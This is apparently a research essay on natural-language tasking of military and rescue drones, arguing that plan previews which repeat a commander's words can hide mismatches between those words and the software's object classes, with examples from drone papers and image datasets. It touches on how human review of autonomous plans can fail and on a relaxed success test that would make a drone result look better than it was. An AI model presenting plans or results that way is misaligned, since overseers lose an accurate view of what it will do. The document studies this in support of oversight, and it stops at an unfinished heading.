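# Shared labels in plan previews and the false impression of agreement with an autonomous system

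## How a commander's words reach the machine and return in the plan preview

A plan preview shows what an autonomous system will do next, and a person reads and approves it before the system acts. It may be a route on a map, a list of steps or a paragraph of text. Previews matter more when commanders give drones tasks in ordinary language instead of plotting waypoints, because they then have little else to judge how the software interpreted the order.

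The plan preview often labels objects with the commander's own words, such as "vehicle" or "civilian structure", while the software behind it sorts objects by its own categories. When a word and the category behind it cover different objects, the preview can look entirely correct even though the plan is wrong.

The example throughout is a single reconnaissance task. A commander with several drones near a village gives the order "follow any vehicle leaving the village and keep away from civilian structures".

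### From the order to the approval

In goal-based tasking, the order states a result and a limit, and leaves the flying to the software. The US Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offered companies up to $100 million in prizes to build an "orchestrator", a layer of software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into machine action. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which launched the contest with the unit and the Navy, asked for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". The harder part of his request was that the human always keep a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why.

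In November the department announced progress towards having one operator direct a mixed fleet (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). Evaluators considered operator workload and the range of vehicles each entry could integrate (ExecutiveGov, *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*). The department will publish results once the competition ends.

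Software then translates the order into something a planning program can use. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a rescue system in which a language model fills in a structured record with fields for the kind of task, the target, the priority, the constraints and the area. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a system that turns the instruction into a formula in signal temporal logic, which expresses conditions that must hold over stretches of time. Its developers used it to fly a real drone around rescue regions and no-fly zones that they had marked out beforehand. Either way, the word "vehicle" has to be translated into a machine class, the category that the software actually uses, which depends on its training data, rules, databases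 and thresholds.

*OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites unnamed people who said OpenAI's technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions in the Pentagon contest, and would not operate the swarm or have targeting authority. Even within that limit, translation can change what the drones do. If it turns "vehicle" into a class that leaves out motorcycles, the drones will ignore motorcycles no matter who holds authority over the rest.

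The next stage is planning. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes a drone system in which a language model produces the whole mission plan in one pass, as an ordered list of actions. A separate program then checks every movement against an altitude band and a boundary around the take-off point. Because the check is purely geometric, engineers can verify it without trusting the language model. In the case of the village order, a geometric check could guarantee a distance from every civilian structure on the software's list, but it could not establish that the list was complete.

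The operator then sees the plan on a screen. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes software that starts from a sentence such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". It picks at most 15 points on an older aerial map, shows them to the operator and divides them among the drones. Ji and colleagues give the operator three views of the plan: a summary in plain language, the model's reasoning on request, and the code that the drones will run. No drone flies until the operator confirms the plan, and if the operator rejects it, the software plans again. Some systems omit this step. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which users stated an objective and the software then ran the mission from take-off to landing without human intervention.

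Approval does catch some errors. Ji and colleagues had ten drone operators work through ten simulated disaster scenes with each of four methods. Missions succeeded in 94 per cent of trials when the operator reviewed the plan and in 62 per cent when the same system flew its first plan unreviewed. But the failures without review came from sudden wind zones, badly placed relay drones and faulty paths around obstacles, which an operator can learn about from a map or a weather alert. The simulator's "survivors" were fixed sources of heat, so operator and software could not disagree about what a survivor was, and the experiment could not show whether review catches such disagreements. Sautenkov and colleagues tested no operators, and they list whether people catch errors in the preview as the first question for a future study.

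### Four routes from the word to the screen

Suppose the preview for the village order reads "Follow vehicles leaving village. Avoid civilian structures." How much of this apparent agreement is real depends on how the words got into the preview.

A label is the word or symbol the display uses for a machine class. The extension of a word or machine class is the set of objects it applies to, such as all the objects the commander would count as vehicles, or all those the software would. A shared label is a label that is also the commander's own word. A hidden mismatch is a shared label whose extension differs between commander and machine without the display showing the difference. Labels can reach the screen by at least four routes.

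Some detectors have a fixed list of classes. Developers choose and name the classes, then train the detector on examples, all before any commander gives an order. PEACE can run on a detector of this type. Uysal and colleagues limited their test orders about objects to five words (person, car, bench, traffic light and fire hydrant) because those were the objects available in their simulator. They also report that when an order asks for a class the detector does not supply, the planner declines to act, and if this continues, the search degenerates. An operator can see that failure. A mismatch is harder to notice when the list includes the commander's word but the developers meant something narrower or wider by it.

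Developers' class names are often not the words that soldiers use, so a display may translate them using a table of terms. "Car", "truck" and "bus" might all become one map symbol for a vehicle, and "building" might become "civilian structure". These examples are hypothetical, since none of the drone systems described here documents such a table. The second substitution is dangerous because a camera records only roofs and walls, while whether a building is civilian depends on who uses it and for what. The screen would then show a judgement that no part of the software has made.

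The plain-language summary in the system of Ji and colleagues comes from a language model that had the operator's own words in its input. Such a model can repeat the word "vehicle" on the screen whatever the detector's class covers. The repetition may also affect more than the preview. In *UAVGENT* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), an operator can give an order such as "Follow the red car", and the language model stores its own summary of the order in memory. At regular intervals, the model compares what the drones are doing with that summary and corrects them if they have strayed. If the summary misread the order, every later check would miss the error, because the drones are compared only with the summary. The paper's mathematical guarantee has the same gap. It bounds how far the drones can stray from their reference positions, but it assumes that the language model's error in setting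 those positions stays within a limit.

Such words can also mislead a machine reader. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, connected eleven language models to simulated drones through a set of software tools. On missions with several legs, the tools reported progress as if for the whole mission when their data covered only single legs, and the models acted on those reports. Ramos Silva and Burke propose that the component that holds the facts about the mission should also report them. By the same reasoning, the label in a preview should come from the component that does the classifying, not from a summary that a language model writes from the order.

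An open-vocabulary detector is an image model that searches for whatever a typed word or phrase describes, with no fixed list of classes. In *GoalSwarm* (2026), a system for indoor searches, each drone runs such a detector on its camera images, obtains a confidence between 0 and 1 that the target is in view, and enters the result in a map that it synchronises with the other drones. With a detector of this kind, the commander's word can appear on the screen simply because it was the input. The match is then guaranteed, so it doesn't show which objects the system treats as vehicles when the commander enters "vehicle". Those are whatever objects the model scores highly enough for that word, and nobody has specified them in advance.

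On Sautenkov and colleagues' drones, a small image model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether flames or smoke are visible. The drone reports the frame if the probability of "yes" passes a threshold, which the researchers set between 0.55 and 0.74 depending on the scenario. They later reworded the questions for vehicle collisions and oil spills and flew some of those missions again. Changing the wording or threshold can change which frames count as an "oil spill", even though the scenario's name stays the same.

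Products may well mix the routes. A language model could write the summary while a detector with fixed classes picks the objects. The sentence the commander reads and the behaviour he or she approves would then come from different components.

### Hidden mismatch and classification error

It is tempting to file all this under inaccurate detectors. That would be a mistake, and the village shows why.

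A commander may count motorcycles as vehicles when the machine's vehicle class covers only cars, trucks and buses. If a motorcycle leaves the village, no drone follows it. This is a hidden mismatch between the two definitions, because the detector has worked exactly as its developers built it. If a truck leaves along a shaded track and the detector classifies it as a shed, the software has made a classification error, because the truck is a vehicle under the developers' own definition.

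More training images, a better camera or a new model may reduce classification errors, which an ordinary accuracy test measures. But testers score a detector against the definition of the class it was built to recognise. If that definition excludes motorcycles, a detector could score 100 per cent and still miss every motorcycle that leaves the village.

Iannoli and colleagues give a non-military example of each kind of problem. In one of their simulated missions, drones collected sensor readings and the language model had to start irrigation if the soil was drier or the air hotter than stated limits. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each gathered all the readings in 90 per cent of runs but made the right decision in only 40 per cent. Because the rule was explicit, the wrong decisions are errors in the ordinary sense. In another mission, the drones had to cover a rectangular area. When the researchers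 withdrew a planning tool, they relaxed the test of success, so that a run succeeded if at least one drone took off and landed inside the rectangle and no drones collided. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run by that test. The paper states the criterion, so its readers need not be misled, but a commander who saw only "area coverage: success" on a screen would probably suppose that the drones had covered the area.

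Two users of the same word are most likely to differ on boundary cases, which are objects near the edge of a category, such as a tractor, a handcart or a half-built house. In the village order, if the class "vehicle" is too narrow, the drones miss something they should have followed. If "civilian structure" is too narrow, they may fly close to a tent where a family lives, and the preview will still show them keeping away from civilian structures.

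Having the software ask the operator questions would not catch every mismatch. In *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation (2026)*, a drone had to fetch medicine from one of several boxes, and it asked the operator aloud a question such as "Should I take the red box?" The paper reports success in every real-world trial. But the drone asked because its software had found more than one candidate. A motorcycle that falls outside the machine class would not be a candidate, so the software would not ask about it.

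### What the backbrief adds

Armies faced this problem long before they had drones, because human subordinates can misunderstand orders too. *I Don't Know What I've Said* (Crissman, 2022), by a retired US major general, describes three linked techniques for dealing with it: the commander's intent, the confirmation brief and the backbrief. In a confirmation brief, subordinates state their understanding of the intent, which lets the commander find gaps and discrepancies (Marine Corps University, *8-23 Brief Purpose*). In a backbrief, they explain how they intend to carry out the order. In some military usage, "backbrief" covers both.

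Like a backbrief, a plan preview comes before the action, describes how it will be carried out, and gives the commander a chance to object. But it may not show how the system has interpreted the order, which is what makes a backbrief informative. A lieutenant who has taken "vehicle" to mean cars and trucks will plan on that basis, and may well say "I'll put a team on the paved road", at which point the commander can mention the motorcycles on the footpath. The commander can catch the misunderstanding because it shapes both the lieutenant's plan and the lieutenant's account of it. If the lieutenant merely repeated the order word for word, the commander would learn only that the lieutenant had heard it. A preview that repeats the commander's own label is close to that second case, and the part of the software that produces the words may have no connection with the part that sorts the objects.

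Few experiments have directly tested whether shared labels mislead commanders, so most of the evidence has to come from related work. Theory can show how little a matching word proves, and measurements of machine classes can show how far their contents differ from ordinary usage. Studies of conversation provide evidence on whether people notice when they mean different things by the same word, and experiments with operators provide evidence on how well people check a machine's plan or explanation. Accident and incident records include cases in which one label stood for two things, though investigators seldom try to isolate that cause. Research on displays is closest to practice because it compares what people detect when a screen shows them different things about the same plan.

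## Theory: why matching words are weak evidence of matching meaning

An observation supports a claim only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the claim were false. For example, a fuel gauge with its needle painted on at "full" is useless even when the tank is full, because the needle would be in the same place if the tank were empty.

The word "vehicle" in a plan preview may not show whether the commander and the software count the same objects as vehicles. If they do, the preview reads "Follow vehicles leaving village". If the software leaves out motorcycles that the commander would include, the preview reads the same.

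Bayes's rule puts this in numbers. It takes the odds that a person gave the claim beforehand and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(word appears | same extension) / P(word appears | different extension)

When a language model copies the word from the order, or an open-vocabulary detector receives it as input, the preview will almost certainly show the same word whether or not the commander's and the system's meanings match. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and a commander who was 70 per cent confident that the meanings matched before reading the preview should still be about 70 per cent confident afterwards.

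A matching word is slightly better evidence when a detector has a fixed list of classes. Its developers could have called the class "car" or "boat", so the word "vehicle" rules out some gross misunderstandings. But commanders are more likely to be unsure whether the class includes motorcycles than whether the drones will follow boats. Developers might well have written "vehicle" with or without motorcycles in the class, so the matching word is still only weak evidence of matching meaning.

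The meanings may still match. A commander who has worked with the system for a year may have good grounds for being 95 per cent confident that they do, but those grounds come from the year's work, and a copied word on the screen adds nothing to them.

### An invented count of the village

A made-up example shows how much a commander could learn from different previews of the same plan. Suppose the drones have photographed every object in and around the village. If the commander went through all the photographs, he or she would call 44 objects vehicles. The machine class contains 40. Both include the same 34 working cars, trucks and buses. The machine class omits ten motorcycles and tractors that the commander would include, and adds six burnt-out wrecks, which the developers' rules treat as cars but the commander would not count.

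The detector makes no classification errors in this example, but only 34 of the 50 objects on at least one list are on both, an overlap of 68 per cent.

Suppose the preview shows "40 vehicles". A commander with no separate count learns nothing from that about what the class contains. The two lists disagree about 16 objects, but the omissions and additions partly cancel, so even a commander who knew that the right number was 44 would see a gap of only four. With four more wrecks in the village, both totals would be 44 and the lists would disagree about 20 objects.

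Pictures are better, if the software picks them in the right way. Say the preview shows five of the machine's 40 vehicles, chosen at random. The first picture avoids the wrecks with probability 34/40, the second with probability 33/39, and so on:

34/40 × 33/39 × 32/38 × 31/37 × 30/36 ≈ 0.42

If the lists don't match, the commander has about a 58 per cent chance of seeing at least one wreck in five pictures, and about a 95 per cent chance in fifteen. Seeing no wreck in five pictures is also informative, because that result was certain if the lists matched and had only a 42 per cent chance if they didn't. If those are the only two possibilities, a commander who began 70 per cent confident that the lists matched can now be about 85 per cent confident.

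A designer may prefer to show the five pictures in which the detector has most confidence, since they are likely to be clear and easy to recognise. If at least five intact cars score higher than every wreck, the commander will see no wrecks, however many the class contains. The five pictures will then be the same whether or not the class includes wrecks, so the commander can't use them to find out whether it does. This may not always happen, since a wreck that still has its roof and wheels may score well.

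The ten omissions are a harder problem because the pictures show only the 40 vehicles the machine detected. The commander could look at all 40 and see no sign that motorcycles and tractors were left out. A commander who already knew that a tractor stood by the well might notice that the map had no symbol there, but a display that shows only detections can't supply that local knowledge. To reveal the omissions, the display would have to be designed to show what the software left out.

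The mission makes this lopsidedness worse. Wrecks do not leave villages, so the six additions would do no harm to an order to follow whatever leaves, but the motorcycles and tractors do leave. In this example, random pictures can therefore directly reveal only the harmless part of the mismatch. Spotting a wreck may still help, because a commander who finds one surprise in the class has a reason to ask about others.

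### What repetition shows in conversation

People routinely treat repetition as a sign of understanding, and this works well enough in everyday life. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) gives an influential account of how they do it, based on a large collection of secretly recorded British conversations. On this account, contributing to a conversation takes more than saying something. The speaker and the listener must also reach a mutual belief that the listener has understood what the speaker meant, well enough for current purposes. This joint work is called grounding.

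Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, point out that understanding can never be perfect, so people aim for enough of it "for current purposes." Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, writes that speakers need evidence that their partner heard the utterance and took it as intended.

Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence of understanding that a listener can give, graded "roughly from weakest to strongest": keeping attention on the speaker, starting a relevant next turn, acknowledging with a nod or "uh huh", demonstrating what the listener has understood, and displaying the speaker's words verbatim. Verbatim repetition ranks highest, so a preview that repeats the commander's own words would seem to offer the best evidence.

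That is a problem for the argument about painted needles, but the same paper contains most of the answer. It distinguishes hearing a speaker's words correctly from understanding what the speaker meant by them. A verbatim repetition shows what the listener heard, while a paraphrase shows what the listener understood. The paper's examples of useful repetition include a telephone number and a book's identification number, "F six two", which the listener repeats and the speaker confirms. Understanding a number takes little more than getting the characters right, but a listener can get every word of "any vehicle leaving the village" right and still misunderstand whether it includes tractors.

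In *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, Traum sees little support for this ranking. He argues that a demonstration is usually better evidence than a display, since it shows some understanding as well as perception. Traum seems right about orders given in words. The original ranking works where the main risk is mishearing, and a commander's typed order carries almost no such risk.

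In one of the recorded conversations, a demonstration of understanding revealed a misunderstanding. A speaker asked who "evaluates" a property, and the partner answered that it was the surveyor for the building society. The speaker replied that he had meant who decides the price at which it goes on the market. The answer exposed the difference because it depended on how the partner had interpreted "evaluates". If the partner had only said "you want to know who evaluates the property", both could have carried on without noticing that they understood the word differently.

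Traum makes a similar criticism of another of the five kinds, the relevant next turn. Sometimes a listener's response would have been just as relevant if the speaker had said nothing, so it is hard to tell whether the listener accepted what was said or didn't notice it. Similarly, the drones would take off and head for the village under either a wide or a narrow reading of "vehicle", so their departure is no evidence of which reading the software used.

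The speaker must also accept the listener's evidence of understanding. Clark and Schaefer propose that people expect weaker evidence at each step, because otherwise they would go on confirming confirmations forever. In the exchange about the book number, the repetition gets a "yes", and the "yes" gets a "thanks very much". A commander who presses "approve" on a preview is giving the "yes". This is efficient when a human partner had to work to produce the repetition, but it works poorly when the system only copied the words, because a brief "yes" is enough only after a stronger check. Traum mentions computer users who must click "okay" on an incomprehensible message before they can continue, and he doubts that such clicking will always be enough to secure understanding.

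Between people, repeating a phrase is some evidence of understanding. A lieutenant who repeats "any vehicle" has normally given the phrase some thought, and a puzzled one would probably have asked whether motorcycles count. The taped conversations contain many checks of this kind. When one speaker asked what to do about "this boy", the partner first said "Duveen?" to confirm which boy it was. If a partner could easily have asked and didn't, the silence is also some evidence of understanding. When software copies the noun, neither the repetition nor the lack of a question depends on what the noun means.

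### Agreed terms and copied terms

Repetition can also support an inference about how a partner sees the thing under discussion. In one of Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark's experiments, people in different conversations had only about a 10 per cent chance of choosing the same term for the same common object. But two people who repeatedly discussed an object in the same conversation came to use the same words for it. In 1996 Brennan and Clark proposed that an established term marks a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement to think of the object in a particular way. For example, two people who settle on "the getaway car" for a parked saloon have agreed, for now, to think of it as a means of escape.

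The 10 per cent figure explains why the inference is reasonable. When an object could be called many things, a partner who uses the speaker's term has probably adopted it from the speaker. On the generous assumption that adopting the term always means adopting the view behind it, a match could favour a shared view by as much as ten to one. But *When conceptual pacts are broken*, a later study, allows that a repeated term may reflect either a real pact or only the precedent of having used that expression for that object before. A partner who is following precedent may not have agreed to anything, so even among people the ratio is lower than ten to one, though still above one.

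For software that copies the term, it is one. The commander's word was certain to come back, and no alternative was in the running.

Conceptual pacts also cover less than an order does, because they concern particular objects that both people are already discussing. Agreeing to call one parked machine "the truck" doesn't determine what to call the tractor behind it. "Any vehicle leaving the village" covers objects that neither the commander nor the drones may have seen yet, so even a pact about a truck they had already discussed would not settle which borderline objects count as vehicles.

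### Gavagai and G0034

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine's best-known example shows how wide the gap between words and meanings can be. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) applies it to AI. A linguist is translating an unknown language when a native speaker points towards a rabbit in the grass and says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean a stage in the life of a rabbit, or an undetached part of a rabbit. Anyone who points at a rabbit also points at those things, so all of these translations fit whatever the linguist can observe.

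Rane and colleagues use the argument to reject the idea that a system that uses English words fluently must mean by them what people mean. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. Such a classifier would agree with people about every picture of a wolf in snow, but it could also label a dog in snow a "wolf".

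The village problem is easier than Quine's. Pointing cannot separate a rabbit from its undetached parts, but a single picture of a motorcycle, together with the software's answer, shows whether the software's class includes motorcycles. The preview leaves this evidence out. A commander also needs less than the shared conceptual structure that Rane and colleagues want as the basis for judging mutual understanding. For one evening in one village, it would be enough if the commander and the software applied the label to the same objects there, even if the software did so for very odd reasons. Those reasons matter when the drones move to another village. Two criteria can agree about every object seen so far and disagree about the next, so a clean check in one village is weaker evidence about another where people use different vehicles.

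Quine's linguist knows that a foreign word needs translating, but a commander who reads "vehicle" in English has no such warning. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about this effect in his own field. Programmers were giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which made it easy to believe that the programs understood things or had goals. He called these names wishful mnemonics. Ireson-Paine's appreciation, which shares the title *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* with McDermott's paper, describes them as names for what a programmer would like a program to do, rather than what it does. McDermott thought the programmer was the person most likely to be misled, and he admitted to using such names himself.

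His remedy was to use names without meaning. A researcher who has written a main loop called "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone can still be persuaded that it implements some part of understanding. If no one can, the case for the program depended on the name.

The same exercise works on a preview, which might then read "Follow G0034 leaving village. Avoid G0112." No commander would approve that without asking what G0034 contains, a question the original wording made easy to skip. The plan hasn't changed, and the commander has lost no information about the boundaries of the class, because the word "vehicle" never supplied any. McDermott meant his rule as a discipline for programmers, and a screen like this would be hopeless in the field, because a meaningless code removes a false reassurance without putting any evidence in its place. The exercise is more useful as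 a private test for designers, who can replace every label with a code and see what a commander could still use to judge the plan.

Ireson-Paine also notes that McDermott spent three pages on the wishful use of "is a", the link a program uses to record that one kind of thing belongs to another. The hypothetical table that turns a detector's "building" into the display's "civilian structure" would depend on such a link.

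### Why shared words usually work between people

One objection is that people exchange orders, recipes and directions in ordinary words every day, usually without serious problems. Someone can ask for an espresso in an unfamiliar café and get roughly the drink they expected. If matching words were such weak evidence of matching meaning, these exchanges should fail far more often.

The objection is correct about people. In Bayesian terms, the odds that two people share a meaning are already high before the word appears. Rane and colleagues explain that one person may hear "apple" and think of a sweet red one while another thinks of a tart green one, but both have handled, eaten and talked about apples, and their experiences are alike enough for the word to work. With "love" or "democracy", that is often not enough, and people have to talk until they find out what the other means. Shared words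 work between people because they have similar bodies and senses, shared experience and constant small corrections. Rane and colleagues conclude that the standard of proof should be higher for a machine, because the listener cannot assume these conditions hold.

Some words also need more support than others, because people agree less about what they cover. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, distinguish a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its intension, the properties that decide what belongs to it. The earlier research they review found low agreement between people about extension. People differed less on concrete concepts than on abstract ones, and they agreed most on words at a middle level of generality, such as "apple", compared with broader words like "fruit" or narrower ones like "Granny Smith".

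The words in the village order do badly on this scale. "Car" is at the middle level, and "vehicle" is one level broader, like "fruit". "Civilian structure" is also broad, and less concrete. Commanders have a good reason to use broad words, which cover things they cannot list in advance, but even two people are less likely to agree on what such words mean.

Durstewitz and Buehler give a small reason to doubt that showing a definition on the screen would help. They collected short personal definitions from 125 people and tested whether a simple classifier could use a person's definition to predict which things that person would include. It was right 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, and people's own consistency set a limit of about 89 per cent. Some of the shortfall may be due to the classifier, which compared texts by their position in a numerical space. But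 the result fits the village example, in which two people could both accept "a machine for carrying people or goods" and still disagree about whether a wreck counts.

### Common ground between soldiers and software

Military teams have stronger supports for common ground than strangers in a café. Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022), in *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, examine which of these supports remain when one team member is a machine. In their example, an operator and a software agent at an air-defence post watch the same airspace. The agent decides to send a friendly aircraft, "hawk1", to identify an unknown track by sight, but the operator wants the same aircraft to fly a patrol. Their different choices make the disagreement visible and give them a chance to discover that they hold different beliefs about the track. If their beliefs differed but they favoured the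 same action, or described it in the same words, neither would have a reason to check whether their beliefs matched.

Trained soldiers share much of their common ground before anyone speaks, because they have learned the same procedures and practised seeing situations in similar ways. Wray and colleagues judge that differences rooted in perception are negligible at this stage between human operators, but not between an operator and a machine. If the operator makes a rule for handling "fast-moving threats" and the agent has no definition of that loose category, they start without a shared understanding of the rule. They may later settle on an object as a common reference point, then find that each had picked a different one. The researchers rank weak initial common ground and differences in perception as the two main areas of difficulty. This ranking is expert judgement based on their experience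 building military systems, consultation with other specialists and documents such as procurement requirements, and they did not test it experimentally.

The paper also contains the best argument against worrying about labels. Wray and colleagues expect cultural differences in vocabulary, such as "truck" and "lorry", to cause few problems for an agent built for one well-defined job, because operators train for that job, developers design for it, and both use a controlled language with prescribed terms. They think that teaching such an agent each operator's personal vocabulary would have negligible benefit. This is a fair point, because if doctrine says exactly what counts as a "hostile track", and the developers built the class to that definition, there is good reason to think the operator and the agent mean the same thing by the label.

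Plain-language tasking removes much of that support. It appeals because a commander can tell drones to "follow any vehicle" without learning a controlled vocabulary, but the commander then uses the everyday sense of "vehicle" while the system uses a class that someone else defined for another purpose. Even a doctrinal term would need a check, because a detector learns from labelled pictures, and the people who labelled them may not have used the manual's definition.

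People normally repair such a gap as they go along. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* describes grounding with machines as typically "one-sided and fixed". The human does almost all the work, and the agent does not adapt its understanding to what the human knows or expects. The paper hypothesizes that grounding would improve if the agent kept three models: what it takes to be true, what its teammate probably believes, and what the two of them share. The second model matters most for a hidden mismatch, and the commander's order adds very little to it. The word "vehicle" does not show whether this commander counts motorcycles, so the software would need the commander's verdict on a motorcycle to find out.

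## Measurements: what machine classes called "vehicle" and "building" contain

The village example assumed a vehicle class that leaves out motorcycles. Some real classes do, and their developers say so in print. A detector with a fixed list of classes learns each class from thousands of pictures in which people have marked and named objects. The objects those people marked or skipped largely determine what the class contains.

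Published collections of overhead images are the easiest place to look, because researchers usually publish the class lists with them. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes a collection of satellite images with about a million marked objects in 60 classes. Several of its makers worked for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency or for Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, the earlier name of the unit that launched the drone contest. Militaries mostly don't publish the classes their fielded systems use, so xView may be the closest match available to outsiders, though they can't check how similar its classes are.

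Xia, Bai and colleagues marked objects in 2,806 satellite and aerial images for *DOTA* (2017), and Ding, Xue and colleagues enlarged the collection to 11,268 images for *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2021). *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes VisDrone, a set of drone photographs and videos from 14 Chinese cities. *VDD* (2023) describes another drone collection, in which annotators assigned every pixel to a class.

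| Collection | Source | Vehicles it includes | Vehicles it leaves out or puts elsewhere | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xView | Lam and colleagues | Cars, buses, eight kinds of truck or trailer, railway stock, and "engineering vehicles", which include tractors and tower cranes | No class for motorcycles or bicycles | Huts, tents, sheds, hangars and damaged buildings all come under "building"; storage tanks do not |
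| DOTA | Ding and colleagues | "Large vehicle" and "small vehicle" | Planes, ships and helicopters have their own classes | No class |
| VisDrone photographs | Zhu and colleagues | Cars, vans, buses, trucks, motorcycles, bicycles and two kinds of tricycle | Ignores forklifts, tankers and other rare types | No class |
| VisDrone videos | Zhu and colleagues | Cars, vans, buses and trucks | No class for motorcycles, bicycles or tricycles | No class |
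| VDD | *VDD* | One class for all motor vehicles | Bicycles go under "others" | Roofs and walls are separate classes |

Suppose two companies build software for the village order, one from VisDrone's photographs and the other from its videos. Neither list of classes includes tractors, and the videos' shorter list also leaves out motorcycles. Both systems could put "vehicle" on the screen, but only the first would follow a motorcycle out of the village. A developer could easily end up with the shorter list, because tracking objects requires video.

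Class lists can show that two systems use the same label for different sets of objects, but not that anyone has been misled. An operator who trained on the second system may know that it ignores motorcycles, in which case the label does no harm. Finding out what operators believed would require a study of operators.

The lists can also mislead developers who build on them. xView has no class called "vehicle", so a developer who wants one has to assemble it from more specific classes and their parents, but the parent labels don't cover everything their names suggest. Lam and colleagues told annotators to use a specific label such as "locomotive" when they were confident, and the parent label when they were not. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) counts only 17 examples of "railway vehicle" in about 600,000 objects, and finds it unclear why xView's passenger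 cars and tank cars don't carry that label as well. The reason is probably that annotators used the parent label only for objects they couldn't identify more precisely. A programmer who asked for every "railway vehicle" would get those 17 objects and none of the locomotives.

xView's annotators could send questions to the dataset team, such as how a "facility" differs from a "building". The dataset also has a "hut/tent" class, whose definition fits what a commander means by telling drones to keep away from a family's tent. But in three experiments with a standard detector of the time, the best average precision for that class was 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.55 for "building". (Average precision measures how well a detector finds objects and ranks true detections above false ones.) The problem here is classification error, which a newer detector might well reduce.

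### How a class changes under the same name

DOTA's "small vehicle" class changed a great deal between versions, although its name and images stayed the same. In the first version, annotators left out objects smaller than about 10 pixels. For version 1.5, they went back over the same 2,806 images and marked those too. Ding and colleagues counted 48,891 small vehicles in the first version and 242,276 in version 1.5, almost five times as many. Small vehicles make up about 90 per cent of the objects added in version 1.5.

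Under the older rule, whether a car counted depended partly on the camera. A car 4.5 metres long is 45 pixels long in an image where each pixel spans 10 centimetres, and nine pixels long where each spans 50. The rule would include it in the first image and leave it out of the second. The same problem arises when a drone climbs, and a commander cannot tell from the word "vehicle" that height matters.

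Researchers also rename classes for their own projects, as in the hypothetical table of terms for the drone display. *A lightweight and accurate YOLO-like network for small target detection* (2022) reports renaming DOTA's "small vehicle" as "car", "large vehicle" as "truck" and "ship" as "boat". Any bus labelled "large vehicle" therefore became a "truck". The paper also reports merging pickups into "car" in another dataset, although xView classes them as trucks.

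*Joint-SRVDNet* (2020) dropped nine of DOTA's 15 classes and merged the other six into a single "vehicle" class. The paper lists these six as planes, ships, helicopters, large vehicles, small vehicles and storage tanks. The storage tanks may have been listed by mistake. If not, the detector's "vehicle" class includes structures that don't move.

Renaming and merging classes are legitimate ways to save work, and the papers disclose them. But a plan preview would show only the final label, without the decisions behind it.

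### What it takes to reconcile classes

In *MSeg*, Lambert, Liu and colleagues (2021) wanted to train one model on seven collections of everyday, indoor and driving scenes. Even after they pooled the collections and merged classes with synonymous names, the 316 remaining classes often conflicted.

For each class, the team looked for the same or a similar name in the other collections and then inspected the pictures. If two classes covered the same things, they combined them. If one strictly contained the other, annotators could sometimes split the larger one. In harder cases, the team merged the classes or marked the objects as unlabelled. Classes with identical names were not always equivalent, and the paper gives "person" in two of the collections as an example.

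The result had 194 classes. To produce it, annotators relabelled more than 220,000 object masks (the outlines that mark which pixels belong to an object) in more than 80,000 images, which took over 1.34 years of their combined time. The relabelling couldn't recover every distinction. Lambert and colleagues judged that annotators couldn't reliably tell "house" from "building" in a typical picture, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that software will separate civilian buildings from the rest.

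A model trained on the pooled classes averaged 33.1 out of 100 on collections it had not seen. The unified class list raised the average to 57.6, and the relabelling raised it to 59.2. Most of the gain therefore came from working out what each class meant, and the expensive relabelling added little on average. Part of the low score for the pooled classes may reflect the model dividing the same objects among near-duplicate classes, which is also a result of trusting the class names.

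Later researchers looked for methods that took less work. *Multi-domain semantic segmentation with overlapping labels* (2021) describes training on the original labels, including those that overlap, with a list of 294 classes. *Automatic universal taxonomies for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022) describes building the common list automatically and reports that it did better than MSeg's in tests. Both papers criticise MSeg for dropping classes to limit the relabelling, though the first gives the number dropped as 100 and the second as 61.

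These methods all rely on labelled pictures. Each collection comes with thousands of them, so researchers or software can compare what two classes cover. For the village, nobody has a set of pictures on which the commander has marked every vehicle.

*Renovating Names in Open-Vocabulary Segmentation Benchmarks* (2024) used GPT-4 to generate better names for what benchmark images show, and people checked the names for the test sets. In a survey of 20 researchers, respondents preferred the new names in 82 per cent of cases. The survey was small and limited to specialists, and a preference for a name doesn't measure which objects the name covers. The result does suggest that many original names described their contents poorly, although researchers had been using them to score models that take words as input.

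### When the commander's word is the search term

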